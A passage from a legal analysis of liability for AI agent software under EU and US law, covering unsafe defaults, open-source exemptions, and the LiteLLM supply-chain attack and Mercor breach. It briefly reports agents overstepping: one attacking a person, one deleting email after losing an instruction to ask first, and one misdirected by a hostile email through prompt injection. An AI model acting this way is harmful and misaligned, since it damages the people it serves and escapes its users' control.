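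Still, putting the duty on sellers could do a lot of good. In the password experiments, most developers didn't attempt secure storage unless someone asked for it. The Act gives every company that sells software in the EU a reason to ask its developers for security. A company that could be fined for an unsafe default also has a reason to choose a framework with safe defaults, or to help a framework's maintainers change unsafe ones.

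This works only if somebody sells a product. A clinic that downloads OpenClaw and runs it for its own use has no manufacturer to rely on. Even if the whole Act had applied in January 2026, it would not have required Steinberger, then an individual with a hobby project, to protect the control panel. The OpenClaw foundation is probably now a steward. Because it employs engineers, it would have to report exploited flaws, but it would have no duty to ship a secure default.

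Hosting companies are harder to classify. Offering free software for download doesn't make a website its manufacturer or distributor. Under the draft, neither does helping a customer install it on the customer's own server. But a company that sells a ready-made agent under its own name, or changes the software substantially before supplying it commercially, could be a manufacturer. A hosting company that opened OpenClaw's port in a paid template might therefore be accountable for that setting, depending on what it sells and where the software runs.

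### The case for sparing maintainers

The European Union says the lighter rules are meant to encourage open-source development, particularly by individuals, small companies and non-profits. *OSS and the CRA* (2025), from OpenSSF, an industry-backed foundation for open-source security, suggests a rule of thumb that manufacturers deal in products, while stewards, maintainers and contributors deal in projects. The company selling the assistant has revenue to pay for tests and years of updates, and the volunteer doesn't. If volunteers had the same duties, many would probably stop publishing, and companies would lose software they rely on.

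Even the lighter role of steward can fit poorly. CPANSec, a security group for the Perl programming language's package library, wants to create a maintainer-owned non-profit cooperative, and it asked the Commission not to assume that every steward is a foundation. This is sensible, since thousands of Perl projects need a shared body to handle security, and their maintainers may not want to hand control to an outside organisation.

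Stewards have also had trouble finding out what they must do. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports on a white paper in which an open-source working group listed how to choose the right national authority as one of the unanswered questions. In June, three months before reporting began, participants at the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) were still asking whether stewards could report to ENISA. Heavier duties would have been hard to justify while such basic questions were unanswered.

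The main objection is that an open port is just as dangerous in free software as in paid software. The Act also gives much the same protection to a small non-profit and to a large company that uses a free library to attract customers. The company has paid staff and may already have written a safer default for its paid version, so sparing it from fines for leaving that default out of the free version does not protect volunteers.

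The case for the exemption is therefore strong for individuals, reasonable for small foundations, and weak for companies that profit from a framework's popularity. Those companies could easily meet a narrow duty to require a login on anything that listens to the network. A general duty to make every agent default safe would be much harder to meet, because a library's maintainers often can't know which tools and permissions an integrator will add.

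Funding could also narrow the gap between the integrator's legal duty and the maintainer's power to change defaults. The Act lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, and an integrator could pay to have a component it uses attested. At the June meeting, the Commission also described a planned fund for open-source maintenance in the EU's next long-term budget. Either source of money could pay for someone to examine a default, but the maintainer would not be obliged to change it.

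### What the Act leaves out

If the booking company runs its assistant as a website, the clinic has nothing to install and the Act generally doesn't apply. The company could use the same library with the same unsafe default and have no duty under the Act to change it. The NIS2 Directive, a separate EU law on network security, covers medium-sized and large cloud providers, so a small company might fall outside both laws.

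This gap is unfortunate because defaults are easiest to fix in a hosted service, where the company controls every copy and can turn on the login for all its customers in one afternoon. The gap exists because the Act regulates products, and the EU dealt with services elsewhere.

The Act does cover a remote service that an installed product needs to work, if the manufacturer developed the service or had it developed. For example, if the clinic's staff use a phone app that depends on the booking company's server, the server counts as part of the product. A language model that another company provides over the internet usually doesn't count as part of the product, even if the assistant can't work without it.

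Harmful behaviour can also fall outside the Act when it doesn't involve a security flaw. Nobody hacked the agent MJ Rathbun before it attacked Scott Shambaugh. It used accounts its operator had given it, and no attacker exploited its combative personality file. A hostile email that misdirects a clinic's bookings is much closer to what the Act covers, because someone has exploited the agent's tendency to follow instructions in text it reads.

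Summer Yue's deleted email is a harder case. Annex I also requires products to protect data against changes the user hasn't authorised. An authority could argue that an agent fails this requirement if it loses an instruction to ask before acting. But the requirement is about cybersecurity, and nobody attacked Yue's agent, so the argument would be weak. The Commission aimed to finish guidance by the end of 2026 on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act, which may settle some of these cases.

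Authorities can make a manufacturer fix a product or pay a fine, but the fine doesn't go to the people the product harmed. Someone harmed by an assistant's unsafe default would need another legal basis for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides one for some kinds of damage.

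## The EU Product Liability Directive and free software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect on 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software for the first time. It makes a company compensate people harmed by an unsafe default, even if the company was careful, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities fine the company. Volunteers who write free software are exempt, but companies that build it into their own products are liable for its defects.

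### Strict liability

An injured person in an ordinary negligence case has to prove that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove only that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A company that tested its assistant for a year and followed every security guide would still be liable if a defect injured someone. A contract can't limit what an injured person may claim under the Directive.

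The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. Under Directive 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in a browser. The Directive therefore covers an assistant that a company runs as a website, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't. A company that builds another firm's language model into its assistant is also liable for the model's defects if the assistant can't work without the model.

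Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had done so by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five with no visible progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). In late November, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) still listed only drafts for Austria and Bulgaria.

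A directive doesn't normally give anyone rights against a private company until national law adopts it. People harmed in a country that misses the deadline may therefore have to rely on the old rules for a while. Bulgaria's draft law would avoid this by applying from the deadline even if parliament passes it late.

The new rules cover only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although an update that substantially changes one may make it a new product.

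### The exclusion for free software

The Directive exempts open-source software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity. According to its introductory text, contributing to such software or putting it in a public repository doesn't place it on the market. Non-profit organisations are normally outside the Directive too. A supplier loses the exemption by charging for the software, or by requiring personal data for anything other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

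Under the Directive, a manufacturer that builds a volunteer's free library into a commercial product is strictly liable to anyone injured by the library's defects, but the injured person can't hold the volunteer liable.

A company that sells a library might also try to avoid liability by arguing that its source code is information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. The Directive's introductory text gives "the mere source code of software" as an example of such information. Many agent frameworks are written in Python, and customers run the source code more or less as the developers wrote it. A court would probably still treat a commercial framework as software, because people run it and don't just read it.

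### Whether "commercial activity" means the same in both laws

The Cyber Resilience Act uses the same phrase, and FSFE (2023), a European group that campaigns for free software, objected to it in both proposals. The EU's negotiators then added explanations to the Act. OpenForum Europe (2023) welcomed the ones on monetisation and financing, and *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience* (Mitchell, 2024) comments on the one about donations.

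Unlike the Act, the Product Liability Directive doesn't mention donations, support contracts or paid editions, and it has no category like the Act's steward. The Commission's guidance on the Act doesn't bind a court in a compensation case.

The Directive and the Act will probably treat free software the same way in most cases, since they define supply to the market in nearly the same words and courts tend to read related laws consistently. A volunteer with a donation link should fall outside both laws. It is less clear what happens when a company gives away a framework to attract customers to its paid platform. Under the Commission's guidance on the Act, the free version is a separate product that the company hasn't placed on the market. But the Directive also covers some free products, such as those given away in a sponsorship campaign, and a judge hearing an injured person's claim might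 see the free framework as advertising for the platform.

The company could reply that the exclusion covers software "developed *or* supplied" outside commercial activity, so giving the framework away is enough, even if paid staff wrote it. That is a fair reading of the text, but the company would be unwise to rely on it until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the question.

### How a court would judge a default

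A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large, rather than a security engineer, is entitled to expect. The court considers how the company presented the product, who it was for and how people would foreseeably use it, including misuse that isn't unreasonable. For example, many people would ask an assistant to free up disk space without first making a backup.

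Warnings protect a manufacturer much less than they do in a negligence case. The court can take them into account, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company that sold a database with an open default could not rely on MongoDB's early reply that users needed to use its security features correctly. The seller of an assistant could not avoid liability by arguing that the model is unpredictable, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

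Under the directive, a safer version doesn't by itself prove that the previous one was defective. A company that wants to tighten a default therefore has little legal reason to delay for fear of seeming to admit fault.

Network defaults should be the easiest to judge. From December 2027, a company that sells software without the secure configuration required by the Cyber Resilience Act may face a presumption that its product is defective, provided the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability to the injured person. Permissions are harder to judge, since people want an assistant to delete things when they ask. A home assistant that permanently erases files without confirmation looks defective, but one that moves them to the trash might not.

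### Proving the case

An ordinary family can't examine an assistant's logs or explain why a language model issued a command. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

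In technically complex cases, if proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The Directive gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain them to benefit from the rule. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this.

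These rules would greatly help someone in Summer Yue's position, who believed that compaction had removed her instruction but couldn't prove it. A court could order the seller of a commercial assistant to disclose the text the model received.

### A claim over a family's lost files

Suppose a German company sells a home assistant for €200. The assistant runs on a family's computer and uses a volunteer's free orchestration library. By default, the library lets an agent permanently delete files without asking, and the company leaves that default in place. In March 2027, a parent asks the assistant to free up space, and it erases a folder of photographs, music and work documents that the family has not backed up.

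| Loss | Amount | Can the family recover it under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's fee for recovering some of the photographs | €1,800 | Yes |
| Music that the family bought and can't download again | €300 | Yes |
| Distress over the photographs that are gone | €2,000 | Only if national law allows it, which is unlikely in Germany |
| Rebuilding one parent's freelance accounts | €2,500 | No, because the parent used the data for work |
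| A client who left because of the missing accounts | €4,000 | No |
| The assistant itself | €200 | No, though sales law may provide a refund |

The losses come to €10,800, of which the family can recover €2,100. The Directive does not cover files used for professional purposes, even occasionally. It is less strict about physical property, and would cover a laptop that the parent used for both work and family life if the assistant had destroyed it.

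The company could ask the court to reduce the €2,100 because the family kept no backup. The Directive allows a reduction when the injured person was also at fault, for example by failing to install an update. Keeping no backup seems less blameworthy than ignoring the maker's security update, particularly for someone who had no reason to expect a permanent deletion.

Few families would hire a lawyer over €2,100, but every copy of the assistant has the same default. If 500 families lost the same amount, the total would be €1.05 million. Consumers can combine such claims under national procedures for group cases, which in Austria, for example, require at least 50 consumers. Once a court finds one copy defective, it can treat others from the same series as defective without examining each one.

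### Who can recover from whom

The seller bears the whole €2,100 cost. The Directive preserves claims between parties that share liability, but the volunteer isn't liable under it. This is reasonable, since the seller could have changed the setting before selling any copies.

If a second company sold the library commercially, both companies would be liable to the family, which could claim the full €2,100 from either. Whichever company paid could seek a contribution from the other under national law. If the first company paid and a court put 40% of the responsibility on the library company, the first company would get back €840.

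The library company isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished assistant, or from instructions that the assistant's maker gave the company. This defence would be strong if the library worked safely inside one folder but the seller gave it access to the whole disk. It would be much weaker if the seller used the library unchanged, because the default would then be the library company's own design choice.

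Manufacturers can also avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available. Member states can remove this defence, as Finland plans to do. Yue has published an account of losing her email, so a company selling an assistant in 2027 could hardly argue that unwanted deletion was undiscoverable.

Small software makers can protect themselves by contract. If the library company has fewer than 50 staff and meets the EU's financial limits for a small business, the seller can agree in advance not to seek a contribution from it. If the seller then paid the family, it would bear the whole €2,100. The family could still sue the library company directly. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and the German government's reason was that ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. It is uncertain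 whether an open-source licence's general disclaimer would count as such an agreement.

### If the family installs the library itself

If the parent instead downloads the volunteer's library from GitHub and sets it up without buying anything, the family's claim under the Directive falls from €2,100 to nothing. The default and the lost files are the same, but nobody supplied the software commercially.

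The same loss therefore brings compensation only when someone was doing business with the software. That is hard on the family, but there is a practical reason for it, because a company can cover the risk by raising its price or buying insurance and a volunteer who charges nothing can't.

Some products fall between the two cases, such as an assistant that works only after the customer downloads a free library. In the Directive's example, a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app, but the owner has to download the app from another company's site. The manufacturer is still liable for the app. By the same reasoning, the assistant's seller would be liable for a library that it presents as part of the product. It wouldn't be liable for a component merely because it recommended a brand or made the connection technically possible. It is therefore unclear whether the seller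 would be liable for tool wrappers that customers add to an agent, although a court judging the agent's own safety would also consider the foreseeable effect of connecting them.

### Harm that the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so a clinic that loses its booking records can't. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A patient who misses a session because an agent cancelled it can't claim for the lost time, but could claim if the missed treatment made an injury worse.

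ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the Directive makes companies pay for injuries but not for purely financial losses, and gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. This is a serious gap for agents that shop, trade or pay bills.

The Directive also doesn't cover leaked data, which it treats differently from destroyed or corrupted files. Much of the danger from OpenClaw's open control panels was that they could leak data. EU data protection law may provide compensation for leaked personal data, but this requires a separate claim, often against a different party. Privacy violations and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under the Directive, and damage to reputation generally doesn't either. Scott Shambaugh could have used the Directive over MJ Rathbun's attack only if the attack had caused him a medically recognised psychological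 injury and there had been a commercial manufacturer to claim against.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and national law

In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for negligence claims, which was meant to help with some of these cases. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a party's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, which left the Product Liability Directive as the EU's main law on compensation for harm from AI.

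Some politicians want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and argues for new rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament is split, and quotes a Green member who said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house. The existing Directive already covers exploding chargers and commercial AI products that injure people, so the comparison is of limited help. The case for a new law is stronger for financial loss, damage to reputation, and harm caused by careless operators who sell nothing.

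For now, those claims depend on national law, which the Directive leaves in place for claims based on contract or fault. French law can compensate financial loss and other harm caused by anyone's fault, while the main German negligence rule protects a narrower list of interests, including health, liberty and property. Denmark plans to make distributors prove that they weren't careless, which could help someone who bought an agent from a reseller.

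The parent who installed the library could in principle sue the volunteer for negligence, but would have to prove carelessness without the Directive's help on evidence. The volunteer's warnings would count for much more than under the Directive, and so might the licence. German lawyers often compare open-source licences to gifts, and a person who gives something away is generally liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence. An unsafe default in a hobby project would seldom amount to either, but it might if the volunteer knew the default was destroying people's files and kept shipping it without a warning.

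## The LiteLLM lawsuits and liability in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's Product Liability Directive, so people harmed by free software mostly have to rely on state negligence and product liability law, which courts have rarely applied to open-source maintainers. A lawsuit from April 2026 may test that law, because it names the company behind LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to language models.

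### Forty minutes on 24 March

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository most Python developers install packages from. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM and had access to its records, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the first version appeared at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes.

The attack had begun by 24 March, when Coopersmith (2026) warned a security mailing list about both versions in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. Some accounts, including ComplianceHub and ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*, wrongly date it to 27 March.

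The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy, but LiteLLM had not specified which version to use, and the system used a compromised one. Trivy ran in the same environment as the rest of the build, where LiteLLM kept its long-lived publishing passwords. With those passwords, the attackers could upload packages to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

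According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the poisoned versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The second version also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so it could steal secrets even if no program on the machine was using LiteLLM.

### The default that spread the attack

A hijacked release, rather than a default chosen by anyone at LiteLLM, exposed those passwords. No safer setting in LiteLLM would have kept the malicious code out. The relevant default is in pip, the standard tool for installing Python packages, which normally installs the newest release of LiteLLM unless a developer specifies a version.

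Some of the people affected may not have chosen to install LiteLLM, since agent frameworks and MCP servers that depend on it could have installed it for them. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image pins each dependency to an exact version.

A framework's maintainers can't easily pin every dependency to an exact version, because two libraries that demand different versions of the same package won't work together. The integrator who assembles the finished product can pin every package, and usually should. But an integrator who stayed on version 1.82.6 to avoid the poisoned releases would have missed version 1.83.7, which fixed the launch-command flaw that OX Security reported.

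Waiting a few days before installing a new version is a reasonable compromise. Dholakia and Jaff plan to do this for the packages in their own build system. Even a one-day wait would have kept out releases that were available for only 40 minutes. But waiting could be dangerous after a public warning like PraisonAI's, when a scanner was probing for vulnerable systems within hours, so integrators need a way to skip the wait for urgent fixes.

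### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train AI models. It said it was "one of thousands of companies" that the attack affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, tells its contractors that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. The notice wrongly calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", perhaps because Mercor confused it with Trivy.

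Those dates affect how much Mercor is to blame. The poisoned packages were available for 40 minutes, but the intruder had access for up to a week. By 27 March at the latest, LiteLLM was telling anyone who had installed the packages to replace every password on the machine. Doing so promptly might have cut the intrusion short, though it would not have protected the data if the intruder took it on the first day. Mercor did not explain in either of its June statements whether it had pinned its version of LiteLLM or when it replaced its passwords.

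According to Mercor (2026), "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive data affected. One of the lawsuits proposes a class of more than 40,000 people, or about 0.8% of five million, so both descriptions could be accurate.

Mercor offered those people two years of free credit monitoring, which is more than the victims of OpenClaw's open panels are known to have received. But it didn't send the individual notices until about three months after the breach.

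### Who sued whom

By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The table lists five of them, based on ComplianceHub's summary of the dockets and *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that filed one of the suits.

| Suit | Court and filing date | Defendants | Main complaint |
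|---|---|---|---|
| Deboni | Northern California, 1 April | Mercor | Negligent protection of contractors' data |
| Gill | Northern California, 1 April | Mercor | No multi-factor login, encryption or monitoring |
| Esson | Northern California, 1 April | Mercor | Failure to protect the tax forms she submitted with each new job |
| White and Beltran | Northern Texas, 5 April | Mercor, Berrie AI (LiteLLM's maker), Delve, up to ten unnamed AI companies | The LiteLLM attack, false security certificates and surveillance of contractors |
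| Ananthula | Northern California, 21 April | Mercor | Negligence, privacy and credit-reporting violations |

According to HR Dive, the early California suits allege negligence, unjust enrichment, breach of implied contract, breach of privacy and unfair business practices. All of these claims concern how Mercor handled data that people had entrusted to it.

The Texas suit goes further up the supply chain. Law360 also lists it among one lawyer's cases in *Aaron C. Christian (Dallas, TX)*. According to ComplianceHub's summary, the complaint alleges that Delve produced at least 494 fabricated compliance reports, and that LiteLLM obtained two security certificates through Delve and displayed them to users such as Mercor. Delve had denied similar accusations in March, according to a Business Insider report that ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reposted. No court is known to have ruled on the accusations.

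The certificates could matter even if LiteLLM's licence disclaims every warranty, because a company that advertises its security, as D-Link did, makes a promise that others may rely on. Mercor could have relied on LiteLLM's certificates, but its contractors probably never saw them, so the argument may help Mercor more than it helps the people suing.

None of these accounts mentions a consolidation, dismissal or settlement, but most date from April, so the cases' status may have changed since.

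Arbitration may keep many of the contractors out of court. ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients, says Mercor's worker agreement requires arbitration and is preparing individual claims. In June, Mercor asked a Texas judge to send a separate dispute about workers' employment status to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). LiteLLM's maker may find it harder to insist on arbitration because it didn't sign the worker agreement.

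### Negligence and the duty of care

The law would treat an unsafe default differently from a hijacked release. Suppose the physiotherapy clinic is in California, and its agent runs on a framework whose control panel has no login by default. A stranger finds the panel, copies the patients' records, deletes a month of bookings and changes one patient's exercise plan. That patient follows the new plan and tears a ligament.

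To win a negligence suit against the framework's maintainer, the patient has to show that the maintainer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. California generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, but its courts make exceptions after weighing factors such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. Many courts are more cautious about imposing a duty when a criminal directly caused the harm.

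Mercor's contractors have a fairly good argument that Mercor owed them a duty of care, since they had to hand over their data as a condition of work. In 2018, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that an employer that collected its employees' data had to take reasonable care to protect it from hackers. The contractors' argument against LiteLLM's maker is weaker, because they gave it no data and may never have heard of it.

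Mixpanel, a data-analysis company, raised that point when it was sued over a November 2025 breach that allegedly exposed data about OpenAI's users. According to Alston Privacy, Mixpanel argued that the plaintiffs were OpenAI's customers, not its own. The plaintiffs dropped the case before the court could rule, so LiteLLM's maker can make the same argument but can't cite the case as precedent.

The maintainer of the clinic's framework is in a weaker position than Mixpanel was, because it designed the panel that let the stranger in and MongoDB's history made the intrusion foreseeable. In the maintainer's favour, it gave the software away, and the duty would be owed to an unlimited number of strangers. A court is more likely to accept such a duty for the torn ligament than for the copied records.

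If there is a duty, an unsafe default is easier to judge than most coding errors. A test from the American judge Learned Hand treats a defendant as careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm without it multiplied by the size of the loss (*B* < *P* × *L*). Suppose each installation has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that costs $5,000, and a login would prevent it. The expected loss is $50 a year. If adding the login costs the maintainer $10,000, spread over 10,000 installations, and costs each operator $5 in time, the burden is $6 per installation. Leaving out the login looks careless even if the risk is a quarter as large.

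Weighing the burden of a precaution against the protection it gives is harder for permissions. Constant approval requests take up users' time and give little protection, so a maintainer who chose a permissive default might have acted reasonably.

LiteLLM's maker would have to defend its release process instead. Dholakia and Jaff have openly described the shared environment, the stored passwords and the unpinned scanner. Their account helps other maintainers avoid the same mistakes, but it also gives the plaintiffs a list of failures to allege. Federal courts generally don't allow a party to use later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, so a maintainer can tighten a default without the change being treated as an admission.

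### Whether free software is a product

Product liability could help the injured patient because, in some states, it doesn't require proof that the maintainer was careless. Many states do require evidence of a reasonable alternative design, which brings the test closer to negligence. Such evidence is easy to find when the defect is a missing login, and PraisonAI's own newer command could have served as evidence here.

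US courts disagree about whether software is a product. They have traditionally reserved the term for physical goods, but some now look at the feature that allegedly caused the harm. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app, but distinguished them from complaints about the ideas the app expressed. A missing login fits this approach well because it is a matter of design, while combative wording in a personality file is closer to expression.

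Strict liability also applies only to those who sell or distribute products commercially, so a volunteer who publishes a calendar wrapper is unlikely to face it. A company that gives away a framework to attract customers is at greater risk, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, includes businesses that provide products free to promote another commercial activity. On that reading, a framework company could be liable for its free version in the United States, even though the European Commission would treat the company only as a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act.

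### Loss without injury or damage

The clinic would probably recover nothing from the maintainer for the income it lost from empty appointment slots. American courts generally don't let people recover purely financial loss in negligence or product liability if they suffered no physical injury or damage to other property. In 2019, California's supreme court applied this rule against businesses that had lost customers because of a nearby gas leak. The clinic might argue that the deleted bookings were property, but courts disagree about whether data counts.

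The copied records fall somewhere in between. Pennsylvania's court allowed the employees' claim although their losses were financial, because the duty to protect their data didn't come from a contract. Courts in other states are less willing to allow such claims. In federal court, people seeking damages also need a concrete injury, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a risk of future harm alone isn't enough. Mercor has reported no evidence of fraud using the stolen data, so it will probably press this point. The plaintiffs can reply that they have already spent time and money protecting themselves.

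Even plaintiffs whose claims survive may recover little. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that a California judge refused to broaden a class that could recover only nominal (token) damages from the software vendor Accellion. If courts treated agent frameworks the same way, maintainers would have little financial reason to fear leaks, which are among the most common dangers of an open panel.

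### Components and licences

A maker of parts isn't normally liable when someone else builds a sound part into a dangerous product. Under the *Restatement*, the maker is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial role in designing the combination and the combination made the product defective.

This defence would protect the maintainer of a memory store that saves everything when an integrator connects it to a mail wrapper that sends without asking. It would give much less protection to the maintainer of a control panel that lets strangers in wherever an operator can reasonably be expected to install it. LangChain's automatic loading of secrets is also hard to describe as a sound part that others misused, because LangChain's own functions triggered the loading. The defence fits MCP's launcher better, because the launcher becomes dangerous mainly when an integrator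 passes it an outsider's command.

A licence disclaimer binds only those who accept it, so it affects the clinic's claims more than the patient's. LiteLLM publishes most of its code under the MIT License, whose disclaimer would be a serious obstacle to any claim by Mercor but not to one by Mercor's contractors. Even against a user, California courts generally won't enforce a disclaimer for deliberate harm, and they may refuse to enforce one for gross negligence. A maintainer who kept shipping an open panel after repeated reports of break-ins could therefore lose the disclaimer's protection.

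Under these rules, the patient with the torn ligament has a plausible claim against a company that publishes the framework and a weaker one against a volunteer who publishes it. The clinic is unlikely to win a claim against either.

### AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to developers, integrators and operators and has no exemption for open source.

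If someone in Scott Shambaugh's position sued in California, the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun couldn't avoid liability merely because the agent wrote the attack on its own. The operator could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that others shared the fault. AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue, so the claimant would still need legal grounds such as negligence or defamation.

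It is less certain whether the law applies to the maintainer of an orchestration library. The maintainer could argue that the library isn't an AI system because it contains no language model. A claimant would reply that the library, once connected to a model, helps decide what happens next. The answer may not matter much, because a maintainer with an unsafe default has better defences, such as that it owed the claimant no duty. AB 316 is irrelevant to the LiteLLM attack, in which attackers stole passwords with ordinary malicious code.

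### The AI LEAD Act and the 2023 cybersecurity strategy

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Congress hasn't enacted the bill, which will lapse if that doesn't happen before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

As introduced, the bill classifies AI systems as products and makes developers liable for defective design and inadequate warnings. Integrators and operators could also be liable if they substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system. The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it could help people whose claims now fail under the rule on purely financial loss.

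Its definition of an AI system might be broad enough to cover an agent framework, and it doesn't appear to exempt free software. A volunteer could therefore face claims that the EU's Directive rules out. The senators could easily exempt non-commercial maintainers, but they would have to decide whether to also exempt companies that give a framework away to sell something else.

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy, published in March 2023, took the opposite approach to maintainers. It said that liability should not fall on "the open-source developer of a component that is integrated into a commercial product". It called instead for laws that would make software companies liable for insecure products and stop those with market power from disclaiming all responsibility.

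That principle would protect the volunteer behind the clinic's calendar wrapper and hold the company selling the booking assistant responsible. It is less clear who would be responsible when an operator installs OpenClaw directly, because nobody has integrated it into a commercial product. A maintainer can't rely on the strategy in court, because it had no legal force of its own and Congress never passed the liability law it proposed.

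### Protection for good practice

Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky's *Shields Up for Software* (2023) proposes a safe harbour that protects software makers from liability if they follow recognised good practices, and automatic liability for those that engage in defined bad ones. James Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* (2024) makes a similar division, basing liability on the features of the finished product and the safe harbour on how the maker developed it.

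For an agent framework, the bad practices could include a network server with no login or a sandbox that fails open without warning. The good practices could include publishing a security contact, pinning the build system's packages and fixing serious flaws within a set time. A volunteer would then know in advance what to do, which negligence law can't guarantee.

A maker can have the right paperwork without being secure. If the allegations against Delve are true, LiteLLM's certificates proved very little, but a safe harbour based on certificates might still have protected it. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner, as most lists of good practices would recommend, and the attackers got in through that scanner. Testing the shipped software would be more reliable. A tester can find out in minutes whether a new installation requires a login, though there is no equally simple test for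 a mail wrapper's permissions.

### Liability for the cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Cooper and colleagues use the same reasoning when they favor strict liability for the party best placed to prevent harm. For a missing login requirement, that party is usually the maintainer. For a bad pairing of model and framework, it is the integrator, and for thousands of open ports on rented servers, it may be the hosting company.

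The person who can most easily prevent a loss may be unable to pay for the loss if it happens. A volunteer could add a login in an afternoon, but a single judgment for a serious injury could cost more than the volunteer owns. Faced with that risk, many volunteers would withdraw their code instead of fixing it.

When it is unclear who could prevent a harm most cheaply, Calabresi suggested putting the cost on the party that can most easily pay others to reduce the risk. In an agent's supply chain, that is normally the integrator, which can look up the maintainer of every library it uses and pay for a safer default. Chinmayi Sharma's *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (2023) also argues that companies that benefit from open-source software should do more to secure it.

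An integrator may prefer to change the setting only in its own product because that costs less. The arrangement also fails when an operator runs the framework directly, as most OpenClaw users do. A claimant would then have to choose between suing an operator who may have little money and a maintainer who charged nothing for the framework.

### Software that fails safely

American courts expect carmakers to protect passengers even in crashes the carmaker didn't cause. In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), Bryan Choi argues that the law should similarly accept that software will contain errors and require its makers to limit the harm when it fails.

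Such a duty suits agents well because nobody can guarantee that a language model will ignore every hostile email. AutoGen's default of stopping when Docker is unavailable would probably meet it, while CrewAI's weaker fallback probably wouldn't. A mail wrapper that can move messages only to the trash would also limit the damage if an agent lost an instruction.

Choi focused mainly on software that can cause physical injury, such as the code in cars. Most of the harm from agents so far has involved leaked data, deleted files or damaged reputations, and a leak is much harder to contain than a collision. Courts would also need a test for agents comparable to a crash test. Until researchers agree on one, experts for each side could disagree about how much damage a reasonably designed agent should be able to do.

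## Proposals for disclosure and technical standards

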